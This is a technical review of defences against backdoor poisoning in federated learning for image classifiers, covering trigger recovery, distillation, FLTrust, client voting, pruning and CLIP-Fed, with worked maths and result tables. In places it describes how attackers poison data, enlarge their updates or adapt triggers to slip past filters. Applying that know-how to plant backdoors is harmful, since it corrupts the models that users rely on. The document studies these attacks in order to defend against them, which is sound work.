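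A real trigger should push the scores strongly towards the target label, which makes $D$ large, and should do so in much the same way for every image, which makes $V$ small. To decide what counts as large or small, the program compares each label's value $u$ with the median $\tilde u$ of all labels:

$$Z = \frac{u - \tilde u}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}\,|u - \tilde u|}.$$

If five labels have $D$ values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the median is 3 and the median deviation is 1, so the last label gets a $Z$ of 11.5. GangSweep averages the $Z$ values for $D$ and $V$ and flags a label if the average exceeds 2. The printed formula gives a small $V$ a negative $Z$, which would cancel the evidence from $D$, so an implementation has to reverse that sign.

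In the main test, every backdoored model scored above 2 and every clean model scored below 2. On a CIFAR-10 model with four triggers, persistence alone flagged four labels, and the combined score identified the correct one. The hardest case to detect was a semi-transparent logo covering the whole image. At the highest transparency tested, the score was 2.10, just enough for detection.

This step uses labels to group clean images by class. The model's own predictions could probably replace these labels, since a backdoored model classifies clean images normally.

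### Retraining on stamped images

The user now adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their true labels and trains the model a little further. This step needs the labels because they correct the model's response to the pattern. Zhu, Ning and colleagues trained for three passes on 10% of the clean validation images plus a similar number carrying the pattern. For the two smallest datasets, they used all the validation images. GTSRB contains traffic signs and VGG-Face contains faces. All figures are percentages.

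| Dataset | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | 0.24 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.9 | 0.15 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 0.44 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| VGG-Face | 97.1 | 5.60 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 76.8 | 9.60 | 96.1 | 98.0 |

The repair also reduced the backdoor success rate to below 1% in CIFAR-10 models with two triggers, four triggers, or a single trigger that appeared at random in either bottom corner.

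The gains in accuracy are harder to believe. The validation sets for VGG-Face and ImageNet contained 2,622 and 1,000 images, and Zhu, Ning and colleagues list the same numbers of test images. If these are the same images, the model was tested on examples it had just trained on. On CIFAR-10, overlap could explain only a small part of the gain, because it could affect at most a tenth of the test images. The original CIFAR-10 model was probably undertrained, since even its clean version reached only 83.5% accuracy. The table is therefore poor evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when it is repaired, though it is good evidence that the backdoors weakened.

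Some repair methods that do not use a GAN also need clean data. *BackFed* lists three from centralised learning, FinePruning, ANP and RNP, that a federated server could apply if it has clean data.

### GANcrop: repair in every round

A user who has repaired a downloaded model is finished, but in federated learning the attackers can plant the backdoor again in the next round. Gan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *GANcrop*, warn that methods from centralised learning often stop the global model from converging. One likely reason is that every repair pulls the model towards the server's own small dataset. GANcrop therefore looks for suspect client models first and repairs only those:

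1. Before federated training begins, the server trains a detector. It simulates a federation on a labelled public dataset, in which some of the simulated clients poison their data.
2. In each real round, the detector sorts the clients' models into benign and suspect ones. This needs no further clean data.
3. A generator recovers a trigger from the suspect side, much as in GangSweep. It uses clean validation images and, unlike GangSweep's generator, apparently their labels too.
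4. The server retrains the suspect side on clean images that carry the recovered pattern and keep their true labels.
5. The server averages the repaired result with the benign models.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 use clean data, but Gan and colleagues do not state how many images any of them needs. GANcrop also needs access to each client's model, so unlike repairing the global model, it does not work with secure aggregation.

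The detector learns by contrastive learning. A network, the encoder, turns each model's weights into a short list of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for two poisoned models or two benign ones, and dissimilar for a poisoned and a benign one. With $s$ for similarity, $u$ and $v$ for two models of the same kind, $v_k$ for models of the other kind and $\tau$ for a scale factor, the loss is

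$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(u,v)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s(u,v_k)/\tau)}.$$

The GANcrop paper calls $s$ a distance, but using a distance would train the encoder to push models of the same kind apart. In code, $s$ must therefore be a similarity, such as cosine similarity.

The larger weakness is the detector's training examples. Gan and colleagues assume that attackers generally place triggers near the edge of an image, where they do not disturb the main task, so they train the detector only on triggers outside the centre. This training does not prepare it for a trigger in the middle, a transparent logo over the whole image, or a natural feature such as the racing stripes that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used. If the detector misses a malicious model, GANcrop averages that model in without repairing it.

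*Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes FedGame, a defence that does not need such a detector. The server recovers a trigger and a target label from the global model and stamps the trigger on a small dataset of its own. It then gives less weight to clients whose models respond to the stamped images. FedGame uses the recovered trigger to filter updates rather than repair the model, but the server still needs clean data.

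### What the 30% threshold hides

Gan and colleagues tested GANcrop on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, whose data were moderately non-IID. Twelve of the clients (30%) were attackers, and they attacked in each of 50 rounds. The defence counted as successful in a round if the backdoor success rate was below 30%.

That standard is lenient. Even FLAME's result in the test by Lian and colleagues would have met it. If a sticker on a stop sign fools the model 29% of the time, the backdoor is still useful to an attacker.

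Counting successful rounds can also rank defences wrongly. A defence that holds the backdoor success rate at 29% in all 50 rounds would count as successful 50 times, while one that holds it at 2% in 45 rounds and lets it reach 100% in the other five would count as successful only 45 times. Yet the second defence has the lower average backdoor success rate, 11.8% compared with 29%. The timing of failures also matters, because five early failures may do no lasting harm, whereas failures in the last five rounds leave a working backdoor in the finished model.

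By this measure, plain averaging and three older defences, including Krum, were almost useless. GangSweep, applied directly to federated training, succeeded far more often but had the lowest main-task accuracy of the six methods. GANcrop's accuracy was the second lowest, lower than that of Krum, which Gan and colleagues criticise as inaccurate. They claim that GANcrop balances security and accuracy better than GangSweep, not that it removes more of the backdoor.

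Another of their measurements casts doubt on the detector. The repaired model, built from the suspected clients, was less accurate than the model built from supposedly benign clients, but its backdoor success rate was much lower. The clients that passed the detector therefore still had some of the backdoor, either because the detector had missed some attackers or because honest clients had inherited the backdoor from the global model they started with. Averaging the two models regains some accuracy but also restores part of the backdoor.

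A round took 477 seconds with GANcrop, compared with 258 for plain averaging and 451 for GangSweep. Over 50 rounds, GANcrop would take about 6.6 hours and plain averaging 3.6. These times cover the steps from the clients' training to the new global model, so they exclude training the detector.

The extra 219 seconds per round seem short for 12 separate repairs. In its original test, GangSweep took an average of 913 seconds to examine one CIFAR-10 model, though on a laptop's graphics processor. GANcrop's server probably merges the suspect models and repairs the result once, which would be consistent with the single repaired model in the comparison above. An implementer should check this, because merging models with different triggers could make each trigger harder to recover.

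### Adversarial distillation

Trigger recovery assumes that the backdoor responds to a pattern the server can add to an image. Adversarial distillation does not need a separate pattern because its generator can make a complete sample with whatever features set off the backdoor. Another model then supplies the correct label.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ADFL*, proposed this approach for federated learning. As Wehbi and colleagues describe it, the server works in three steps:

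1. It trains a GAN to generate samples that reflect the backdoor patterns in the global model.
2. A clean reference model labels these samples.
3. The server uses distillation on the relabelled samples to remove the backdoor from the global model.

Wehbi and colleagues add that the server must hold labelled clean data. The server probably uses this data to train the reference model, before the second step. The reference model then labels the generated samples, so they need no human labels.

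In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Here, the teacher is the reference model and the student is the global model. A common loss for distillation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $q$ is the teacher's probabilities and $p$ is the student's. BayBFed's score also builds on this divergence. Suppose a generated picture of a car contains the trigger for "bird". The teacher assigns 98% to "car" and 2% to "bird", while the poisoned student assigns 5% and 95%. The divergence is 2.84, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

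The teacher does not have to be very accurate to weaken a backdoor. Suppose a teacher trained on a small dataset classifies only 60% of samples correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes. It then gives the attacker's label to only $40\%/9$, or 4.4%, of the samples outside the target class. Training the student on these labels would strongly discourage the backdoor, but another 35.6% of the labels would be wrong in other ways, and the student could learn those errors too. A weak teacher is therefore more likely to reduce the student's accuracy than to leave the backdoor in place.

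A poisoned teacher is much worse. In the test by Lian and colleagues, some extra training on clean images barely weakened the global model's backdoor. If a server saved data by using a model trained this way as the teacher, it could reinforce most of the mistakes that the repair should correct.

Later methods get the teacher from another source or use several teachers. In *Fed-NAD* (Ma, Qi and colleagues), honest clients train the clean teacher on their own data, which moves the burden from the server to the clients. *BadCleaner*, by most of the ADFL researchers, uses several teachers. *MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) also uses several, for federated models that learn from graphs, meaning data about items and the links between them.

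*FLSAD* recovers the trigger by maximising entropy, a measure of how varied the generated patterns are, and then distils the model from itself, using the parts of the input that its layers attend to. The paper reports backdoor success rates of 2%. It also calls the assumption that the server has clean samples unrealistic. SCRUB-FL, by Wehbi and colleagues, has the clients train the generators instead.

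### Why correct labels weaken the trigger

Trigger recovery and adversarial distillation both end by training the model on inputs that activate the backdoor, with labels that contradict the backdoor's output. A model with two features shows why this works.

Suppose that a classifier distinguishes cars from birds. The shape feature is −1 for a car and +1 for a bird. The trigger feature is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The classifier's probability for "bird" is

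$$p = \sigma(a \cdot \text{shape} + b \cdot \text{trigger}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the backdoored model, $a = 2$ and $b = 5$. An ordinary car gets $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%, so the classifier correctly labels it "car". A car with the trigger gets $\sigma(-2+5)$, or 95%, so the classifier labels it "bird".

The server now trains on a triggered car with the label "car". Each training step moves a coefficient against the error, in proportion to the feature it multiplies. With a step size of 1 and the standard loss for classification, the changes are

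$$a \leftarrow a + p, \qquad b \leftarrow b - p.$$

In the first step, $p$ is 0.95, so $a$ rises to 2.95 and $b$ falls to 4.05. The model now gives the triggered car a 75% probability of being a bird. After two more steps, $a$ is 4.10, $b$ is 2.90, and that probability is only 23%. The trigger still counts as evidence for "bird", but the car's shape outweighs it.

The same image with the attacker's label would have increased $b$ instead of decreasing it. An ordinary car would have left $b$ unchanged because its trigger feature is zero. In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger also respond to other features, so ordinary images can change them too. The example still suggests why further training on clean images removes so little of a backdoor, and why the server tries to find a trigger.

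### When the generator finds the wrong pattern

Suppose the generator misses the trigger and finds another pattern that also makes the classifier output "bird". This pattern's coefficient, $c$, is also 5. The server stamps the pattern on the same car, labels it "car" and trains for the same three steps. This time $c$ falls to 2.90, and $b$ stays at 5.

| | Before repair | After finding the real trigger | After finding the other pattern |
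|---|---|---|---|
| Shape coefficient $a$ | 2.00 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Trigger coefficient $b$ | 5.00 | 2.90 | 5.00 |
| "Bird" for a car without the trigger | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| "Bird" for a car with the trigger | 95% | 23% | 71% |

The backdoor weakens slightly because the model now relies more on shape, but it still classifies the triggered car as a bird. The server would not detect the remaining backdoor, because the pattern it found no longer works and accuracy on ordinary images is at least as good as before.

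Zhu, Ning and colleagues got similar results in a real network when they compared GangSweep with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. They varied the attack by shrinking some images, which moved the trigger towards the centre, or flipping some horizontally, which moved it to the other side. Each table cell gives the backdoor success rate after repair, followed by main-task accuracy.

| Attack | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse |
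|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.44% / 91.4% | 7.8% / 91.1% |
| Shrinking | 1.6% / 91.2% | 18.8% / 90.5% |
| Horizontal flipping | 0.6% / 93.3% | 74.9% / 93.8% |

With flipping, Neural Cleanse left most of the backdoor in place, but its model was the most accurate in the table. A server that checked only accuracy would have chosen it over the model GangSweep repaired.

Training on a wrong pattern may still weaken the backdoor. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a model, activated the same group of neurons in a backdoored model as triggered images did. If the recovered pattern and the real trigger share neurons, correcting the model's response to the pattern should also weaken its response to the trigger. In the small example, training would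 then reduce $b$ along with $c$. But Neural Cleanse still left 74.9% behind, so a server cannot count on this.

Adversarial distillation has the same weakness. Wehbi and colleagues write that ADFL's success depends entirely on whether the GAN learns the backdoor pattern. Even a perfect teacher would not help if it labelled only samples without the trigger, because the student would have nothing to correct.

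Attackers can also make the search harder by optimising the trigger during training or changing their attack as the global model changes. Li, Lan and colleagues find that researchers have neglected these attacks and tested federated defences mainly against fixed triggers. GangSweep's persistence test looks for a pattern that works on many images, so it would probably miss backdoors that affect only particular images and have no shared pattern.

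## Why the server rarely has suitable clean data

Trigger recovery and adversarial distillation both need clean data on the server. Besides being free of poison, a usable dataset must be correctly labelled, cover every class, resemble the clients' data and be updated as those data change. The operator also needs a lawful way to hold it.

### Six requirements

Clean data is hardest to obtain lawfully where federated learning is most attractive. Hospitals use federated learning to train a shared cancer classifier because they cannot freely pass on patient records. An operator who asks each hospital for 50 scans is asking for the data sharing they joined the federation to avoid. A public collection or consenting volunteers might provide the scans instead, depending on the disease and the country's law.

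Correct labels for a phone keyboard take almost no effort to get, because the next word someone types is the label. A patient person without special training can label handwritten digits, but labeling tissue samples requires a pathologist.

An operator will find it hard to guarantee that data it did not produce is free of poison. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) warn in *FLTrust* that an attacker could poison such a dataset if it comes from the internet, or an insider could tamper with it. Suppose an operator collects photos of traffic signs online, and some show a stop sign with a yellow sticker but are labelled "speed limit". Retraining on those photos would teach the model that the backdoor's answer is correct.

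Coverage depends on the number of classes. The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has 43. If all signs were equally common, a random sample of 100 photos would miss, on average,

$$43 \times \left(\frac{42}{43}\right)^{100} \approx 4$$

of them. With ten classes, a sample of the same size would almost never miss one.

For phone keyboards, it is difficult to collect clean data that resembles the clients' data. According to Cao and colleagues, Google has employees type with its keyboard, Gboard, to create a clean dataset. This gives Google lawful, correctly labelled text, but its employees may not write like teenagers or people who mix two languages in one message.

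Even a good dataset becomes outdated. A new brand of doorbell changes the network traffic in the homes that install it, and updates from those homes may then look suspicious when compared with reference data from the year before.

### Whether a clean dataset defeats the purpose

Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025), who designed the CLIP-Fed defence, argue that a validation set on the server contradicts the private, decentralised nature of federated learning because it requires central access to clients' data. Wehbi and colleagues object to several defences, including ADFL, on similar grounds, although their own repair method uses 500 clean images.

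This objection is sound if the data come from clients, but Cao and colleagues reply that it does not apply to data the operator gathers independently. Their filter, FLTrust, needs about 100 examples, which they call the root dataset. They consider it affordable to have employees or hired workers produce and label that many by hand, which is certainly true for digits.

An operator with good data can still need clients, because a dataset can be too small to train a useful model and still help to judge other people's updates. When Cao and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the root dataset alone, it reached 79% accuracy, compared with 95% for FLTrust with the clients. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar gap for another filter that uses trusted data. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything.) Training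 on 1,500 trusted images alone gave 60.9% accuracy, compared with 91.3% with the clients, even though 60% of the clients had swapped their labels.

The reply is weaker on whether the server's data resembles the clients' data. In most of their tests, Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset at random from the pool of examples that they then divided among the clients, which guaranteed that the two were similar. An operator who cannot see the clients' data cannot draw such a sample, and may not know how much its own dataset differs from theirs.

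### How FLTrust uses 100 examples

In each round, the server trains the current global model on the root dataset, just as a client would on its own data. The result is the server's own update, $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$, here the difference from the global model, gets a trust score $T_i$ that depends on its angle to $g_0$. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, with the trust scores as coefficients:

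$$T_i = \max\bigl(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\bigr), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

Take a model with two weights, and let the server's update be $(1, 0)$. An honest client sends $(0.8, 0.6)$ and gets a trust score of 0.8. An attacker sends the much longer update $(6, -8)$. Its score is 0.6, and the server shrinks it to $(0.6, -0.8)$. Another attacker sends $(-1, 0)$, the opposite of the server's update, and gets zero. The global model changes by

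$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\,-0.8)}{0.8+0.6} = (0.71,\; 0),$$

whereas a plain average would have moved it by $(1.93, -2.47)$.

The same example shows the danger of a poor root dataset. Suppose the dataset contains mostly one class, and training on it gives the server the update $(0, -1)$. The honest client's cosine is then −0.6, so its trust score is zero. The attacker who sent $(6, -8)$ gets a trust score of 0.8 and, as the only client with a positive score, determines the whole change to the model.

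Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of clients malicious. In the backdoor attack, each malicious client multiplied its update by the total number of clients. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate was 100% with plain averaging and 2% with FLTrust. FLTrust's accuracy was 82%, two points below that of plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust kept the backdoor success rate at or below 3% on all six datasets. Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 digits and found that 100 were enough.

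These are good results, but against an attack that suits the method, since rescaling cancels any enlargement. Attackers who only poison their training data do much better. When Wehbi and colleagues tested FLTrust with 20% to 40% of clients attacking this way, the backdoor success rate averaged 68.4% on CIFAR-10 and 54.8% on traffic signs. Gai and colleagues measured 84.8% on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets-style trigger.

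This is probably because the root dataset contains no triggers, so the server's update carries no information about the backdoor. A malicious client that also trains on the main task sends an update pointing in roughly the same direction as an honest client's. Even a clean dataset that meets all six requirements can leave the server unable to tell the two apart.

### When the clean set is biased

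Cao and colleagues also took a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 100 root images. The adaptive attack, which Cao and colleagues designed against FLTrust, aims to reduce accuracy. The last column shows results for the backdoor attack described above.

| Share of root images from one class | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Backdoor success rate |
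|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 82% | 80% | 2% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% | 3% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

A model with 10% accuracy on ten classes is guessing, and its backdoor doesn't work either, so the zeros at the bottom are not a success.

The 60% row is more worrying in practice. The model loses only three points of accuracy when no one attacks, so an operator who tested the filter without an attack would have had little warning of its weakness. The pattern was sharper on images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. With 60% of the root images from one class, accuracy was 87% without an attack and 11% under the adaptive attack.

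Later tests also found that FLTrust is sensitive to bias in the root dataset, though they differ on how much bias makes it fail. *XFED* (2026) reports that on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, accuracy without an attack fell steadily from 73.9% to 60.2% as the share of one class rose from 10% to 90%. *martFL* (2023), which applies federated learning to a marketplace for data, found that FLTrust could match a rival method only when the root dataset was unbiased.

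The effect of biased data also depends on how the server uses it. In *AGRAMPLIFIER* (2023), FLTrust failed on CIFAR once the bias reached 40%, but a filter that measured the error rate of each client's model on the same biased images kept working. The server can still use a lopsided set of images to detect a model that makes many mistakes, but training on that set gives a misleading update direction. This advantage probably does not extend to backdoors, as Zeno's failure on FEMNIST suggests.

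A dataset can also contain the right classes but have images that look too different from the data the model is learning. The benchmark *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) used photographed house numbers as FLTrust's reference data for models trained on other datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. The house numbers and MNIST both contain the digits 0 to 9. In many of the MNIST runs, accuracy was 11.35%, which is the share of 1s among MNIST's test images, so the model probably classified every image as a 1.

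One remedy is to use several reference sets. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) groups similar clients under local servers, each with its own trusted data, and reports an improvement of more than 50% over FLTrust in the hardest CIFAR-10 tests. This arrangement suits clients that differ by region, such as wildlife cameras. But the operator must find a clean dataset for every group and trust every local server.

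### When the clean set is small or incomplete

For filters that compare directions, the number of examples seems to matter less than which classes they cover. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* found that the size of its trusted dataset had little effect on the best accuracy, and concluded that the dataset mainly needed to cover all classes.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) appears to disagree. Its filter, BR-DRAG, did better than FLTrust even when BR-DRAG's root dataset was missing three classes and FLTrust's was unbiased. However, the test used CIFAR-100, so 97 of the 100 classes remained. With noise in 5% of its root examples, BR-DRAG was also about as accurate as FLTrust with none, although the noise slowed its training.

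The size of the server's dataset matters more when the server uses it to measure error rates. Andreina and colleagues, whose defence BaFFLe has clients vote on each new global model, also tested a version in which the server judges the model alone. When they reduced the server's share of FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, from 1% to 0.1%, the rate at which the server wrongly rejected clean models rose from 0% to 17.9%.

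The number of images per class may explain much of this. With 1% of the data, the server has about 7,300 images, or 118 for each of the 62 classes, so one extra mistake changes a class's error rate by less than a percentage point. With 0.1%, it has only 12 images per class, and one mistake changes the rate by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10, the server's false-alarm rate showed no clear trend. It was 11% with a tenth of the data, 19% with a twentieth and 14% with a hundredth.

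Wehbi and colleagues cite a much higher figure of up to 51.5% false alarms for a defence that inspects clients' gradients using a small reference dataset. At that rate, the filter would reject about half of the honest updates. The figure is weak evidence until someone confirms its source, because the citation number leads to a paper on knowledge distillation that doesn't match this description. The best match in their reference list is *SHIFT*, a 2026 paper on detecting backdoors on the client's side.

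More server data can improve fairness between groups of people as well as accuracy. In *GuardFed* (2025), both improved as the server's data grew from 1% to 10% of the size of the whole dataset.

Fewer studies seem to shrink the clean set for repairs than for filters. Lian and colleagues' repair with 100 images left the backdoor almost intact, but this is only one result. Wehbi and colleagues tested two repairs that use labelled clean data on a traffic-sign model. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 42.4% with Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and to 37.3% with Neural Cleanse. They attribute the drop to entanglement between the backdoor and useful features. Having few clean images for each of the 43 signs could cause similar damage.

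The effect of a missing class should depend on the repair step. Trigger recovery can work without images of the attacker's target class, because the generator starts from images of other classes. But if the backdoor works only on images of one class, as with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' striped cars, trigger recovery needs images of that class. Retraining is at risk whichever class is missing. If the set contains no trucks, for example, the training objective does not penalize the model for losing its ability to recognize them.

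### Letting clients judge the model

The clients together already hold data that meet most of the six requirements. Their data are current, cover the classes that matter to them and never have to leave their devices. BaFFLe uses this by asking clients to check each new global model:

1. The server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new model and the 21 most recently accepted ones.
2. On its own labelled data, each client measures two error rates for every class: how often examples of that class get another label, and how often other examples get that label.
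3. It calculates how these rates changed from each model to the next.
4. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier among the earlier ones.
5. The server discards the new model if at least $q$ clients vote against it.

This works without examples of the trigger because planting a backdoor tends to change the error rates of one or two classes. In the tests, no voting client held any backdoor data.

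The threshold $q$ has to allow for dishonest votes and honest mistakes. Let $M$ be the number of malicious voters, $F$ the number of honest clients who wrongly reject a clean model, and $D$ the number who notice a poisoned one. The vote gives the right result in both cases if

$$M + F < q \le D .$$

If two of ten voters are malicious, one honest client raises a false alarm and five honest clients notice the backdoor, the threshold $q$ can be 4 or 5. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote can withstand three malicious clients in ten if half of the honest ones notice the backdoor. Their estimate assumes that honest clients never reject a clean model, and no threshold would work if half of them did.

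Clients judged models more accurately than the server did. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and adjusted the backdoored model until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three data splits, while the server and clients voting together missed none. It is harder for an attacker to tune a model to pass on other clients' varied data, which the attacker does not have.

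This approach adds communication, because each chosen client has to download about 200 megabytes of past models, or perhaps 20 with compression. The operator must also trust that most voters are honest and have enough data to judge, and that the recently accepted models are clean. If all of them already contain the backdoor, a new model that merely keeps it shows no unusual change.

### Letting clients choose which neurons to remove

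BaFFLe can reject a poisoned model but cannot repair it. *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, uses clients' data to repair the model after training. Work on centralised learning had observed that some neurons respond to the trigger but stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, so pruning (removing) the least active neurons can weaken the backdoor. The server normally needs clean data to find these neurons. In this method, each client instead runs the model on its own examples and records the average activity of every neuron.

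Clients then send the server either a ranking of the neurons or a list of votes. Sending the raw activity would reveal more about their data and would be easier to manipulate. A ranking still gives an attacker considerable influence. Suppose that a layer has 512 neurons and that nine honest clients rank the backdoor neuron tenth for removal. One malicious client ranks it last, and its average position becomes

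$$\frac{9 \times 10 + 512}{10} = 60.2 .$$

If the server removes only 50 neurons, this neuron probably stays in the model. With voting, the same attacker controls one vote in ten and cannot prevent its removal.

The server prunes in the agreed order until accuracy on a small validation set falls below a limit. If it has no validation set, the clients can report accuracy instead. Clients may then retrain the pruned model to recover lost accuracy, but malicious clients also take part, which strengthens the backdoor again.

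In the last step, the server sets extreme weights in the final convolutional layer to zero. These are the weights outside $\mu \pm \Delta\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights. The server starts with a large $\Delta$ and reduces it until accuracy drops. Wu and colleagues reason that after pruning, more neurons support the correct label than the attacker's, so the remaining backdoor needs unusually large weights to produce the attacker's label.

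On MNIST and FMNIST, the full procedure reduced the average backdoor success rate from over 99% to below 2%. On CIFAR-10, against attackers who each planted part of the trigger, the rate fell by more than 70%, with an accuracy loss below 2%. Pruning alone was not always enough, because normal and backdoor behaviour sometimes used the same neurons. The method depends on an honest majority, accuracy reports that the server can trust, and a backdoor that it can separate from useful neurons. An attacker who spread the backdoor over many ordinary neurons and weights would make that separation harder.

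### Borrowing knowledge from a pretrained model

CLIP-Fed, by Gai and colleagues, takes its reference knowledge from CLIP, a model trained outside the federation on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and it produces similar lists for a picture of a frog and the words "a frog". This lets it recognise a class from its name, without examples from the server.

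CLIP-Fed still needs images on which to compare the two models, and it generates them from descriptions such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves". To imitate triggers, it adds noise to the images, but only at the spatial frequencies that visible triggers disturb most. A round then has three steps after the clients have trained:

1. The server clusters the clients' models and averages only those in the main cluster, which must contain at least half of the clients.
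2. It trains the global model's feature layers on the generated images, moving the features of each image towards CLIP's features for the same class and away from those of other classes.
3. It uses distillation, with CLIP as the teacher and the global model as the student.

With a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate was 2.8%, compared with 96.1% for plain averaging, and accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.5%. On CIFAR-100 the backdoor success rate was 0.4%. In separate CIFAR-10 runs, omitting step 2 raised the rate from 2.6% to 6.3%, and omitting step 3 raised it to 7.4%. Omitting either step also lowered accuracy by about six points.

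FLAME, which also clusters client models but does not use CLIP, had a backdoor success rate of 3.6% under the same attack, but its accuracy was only 70.8%. So filtering probably explains much of CLIP-Fed's low backdoor success rate, while CLIP's clearest contribution is to accuracy. CLIP-Fed does not work with secure aggregation because the filter needs access to each client's model.

CLIP-Fed needs no client data on the server, but the operator has to trust that most clients are honest, that the image generator produces images that match its prompts, and that CLIP is free of backdoors. An error in CLIP would pass to the global model in every round. The tests also used subjects that suit CLIP, since aeroplanes, frogs and trucks are common in captioned photographs. CLIP is a much less obvious choice of teacher model for tissue samples, and it cannot process network packets.

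## Checking client updates against generated data

CLIP-Fed takes its test images from a generator outside the federation. Other filters generate samples from the federation's own models, so they don't need an outside model that covers the subject. The server runs each client's model on the samples and rejects the clients whose models produce outputs that look wrong.

An early filter of this kind, PDGAN (2019), uses a GAN to reconstruct training data from the clients' updates. The server measures each client model's accuracy on the reconstructed data and removes any client that scores below a fixed threshold. The server still needs data of its own. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) point out that a GAN-based filter by the group behind PDGAN had to be trained on centralised or external datasets. Any ordinary GAN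 has this problem, because its discriminator needs real examples to train on.

### A generator trained on the global model alone

Zafar and colleagues remove the real examples altogether. They keep the generator and replace the discriminator with the current global model, whose weights stay fixed. GangSweep does the same with a suspect classifier, but its generator starts from clean images. Here the generator starts from random noise $z$ and a requested label $y$, which makes it a conditional generator. In each round:

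1. The server sends the global model $w_t$ to the chosen clients.
2. While they train, the server trains the generator on $w_t$.
3. The generator makes the same number of samples for every class.
4. The server runs each client's new model on these samples and records its accuracy or its loss.
5. The server accepts the clients that score well enough and averages their updates.

Write $f_{w}(x)_y$ for the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to label $y$. The generator learns to minimise the cross-entropy

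$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\bigl[-\log f_{w_t}(G(z,y))_y\bigr].$$

Suppose the server requests a frog and the global model gives the generated image a 10% chance of being one. The loss is $-\ln 0.10$, or 2.30. After more training, the model gives "frog" a 95% chance, and the loss falls to 0.05. The image doesn't have to look like a frog to a person, as long as the global model classifies it as one.

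Zafar and colleagues argue that such samples are useful because they lie along the model's decision boundaries, where its prediction changes from one class to another and where poisoning causes damage. Their formula does not obviously produce samples like that. With two classes, a sample on the boundary has a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, and the loss keeps falling as the sample moves away from the boundary. Stopping the training early may leave some samples nearby. The formula also does not reward variety, so a generator that produced the same convincing frog every time would have a perfect score on frogs. Anyone implementing the filter should check how much the samples differ.

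The generator has to train again every round because the global model changes. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, a 2021 survey, had already listed continuous retraining as a drawback of GAN-based defences. Here, retraining is most demanding in the early rounds and becomes less so as the global model settles. It is also more demanding with non-IID data.

### Three rules for accepting clients

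The server can use any of three rules to turn the scores into decisions. The fixed rule accepts every client above a preset score. The mean rule accepts every client above the round's average. BayBFed also uses the average of its own scores, but it accepts clients below it because lower scores are better there. The clustering rule splits the scores into two groups and accepts the group that contains the highest-scoring client.

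None of the three requires most clients in a round to be honest. Suppose six malicious clients score 10% and four honest ones score 95%. The mean is 44%, so the mean rule accepts only the four honest clients. The attackers would control a median of the updates.

This matters even when malicious clients are a minority overall. Zafar and colleagues used 100 clients and picked ten at random for each of 200 rounds. With 30 malicious clients, each draw has about a 3.9% chance of including at least six of them. They would therefore have outnumbered the honest clients in about eight rounds, and one such round may be enough to wreck a model.

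The tests covered MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, with four attacks meant to ruin the model's accuracy. Malicious clients added random noise to their updates, trained on labels shifted by one class and enlarged the result fourfold, reversed their updates and enlarged them fivefold, or sent a multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients and nearly identical client data:

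| Method | Noise | Shifted labels | Reversed update | Reversed honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric median | 13% | 86% | 76% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 15% | 85% | 76% | 30% |
| Generated data, fixed rule | 56% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| Generated data, mean rule | 87% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
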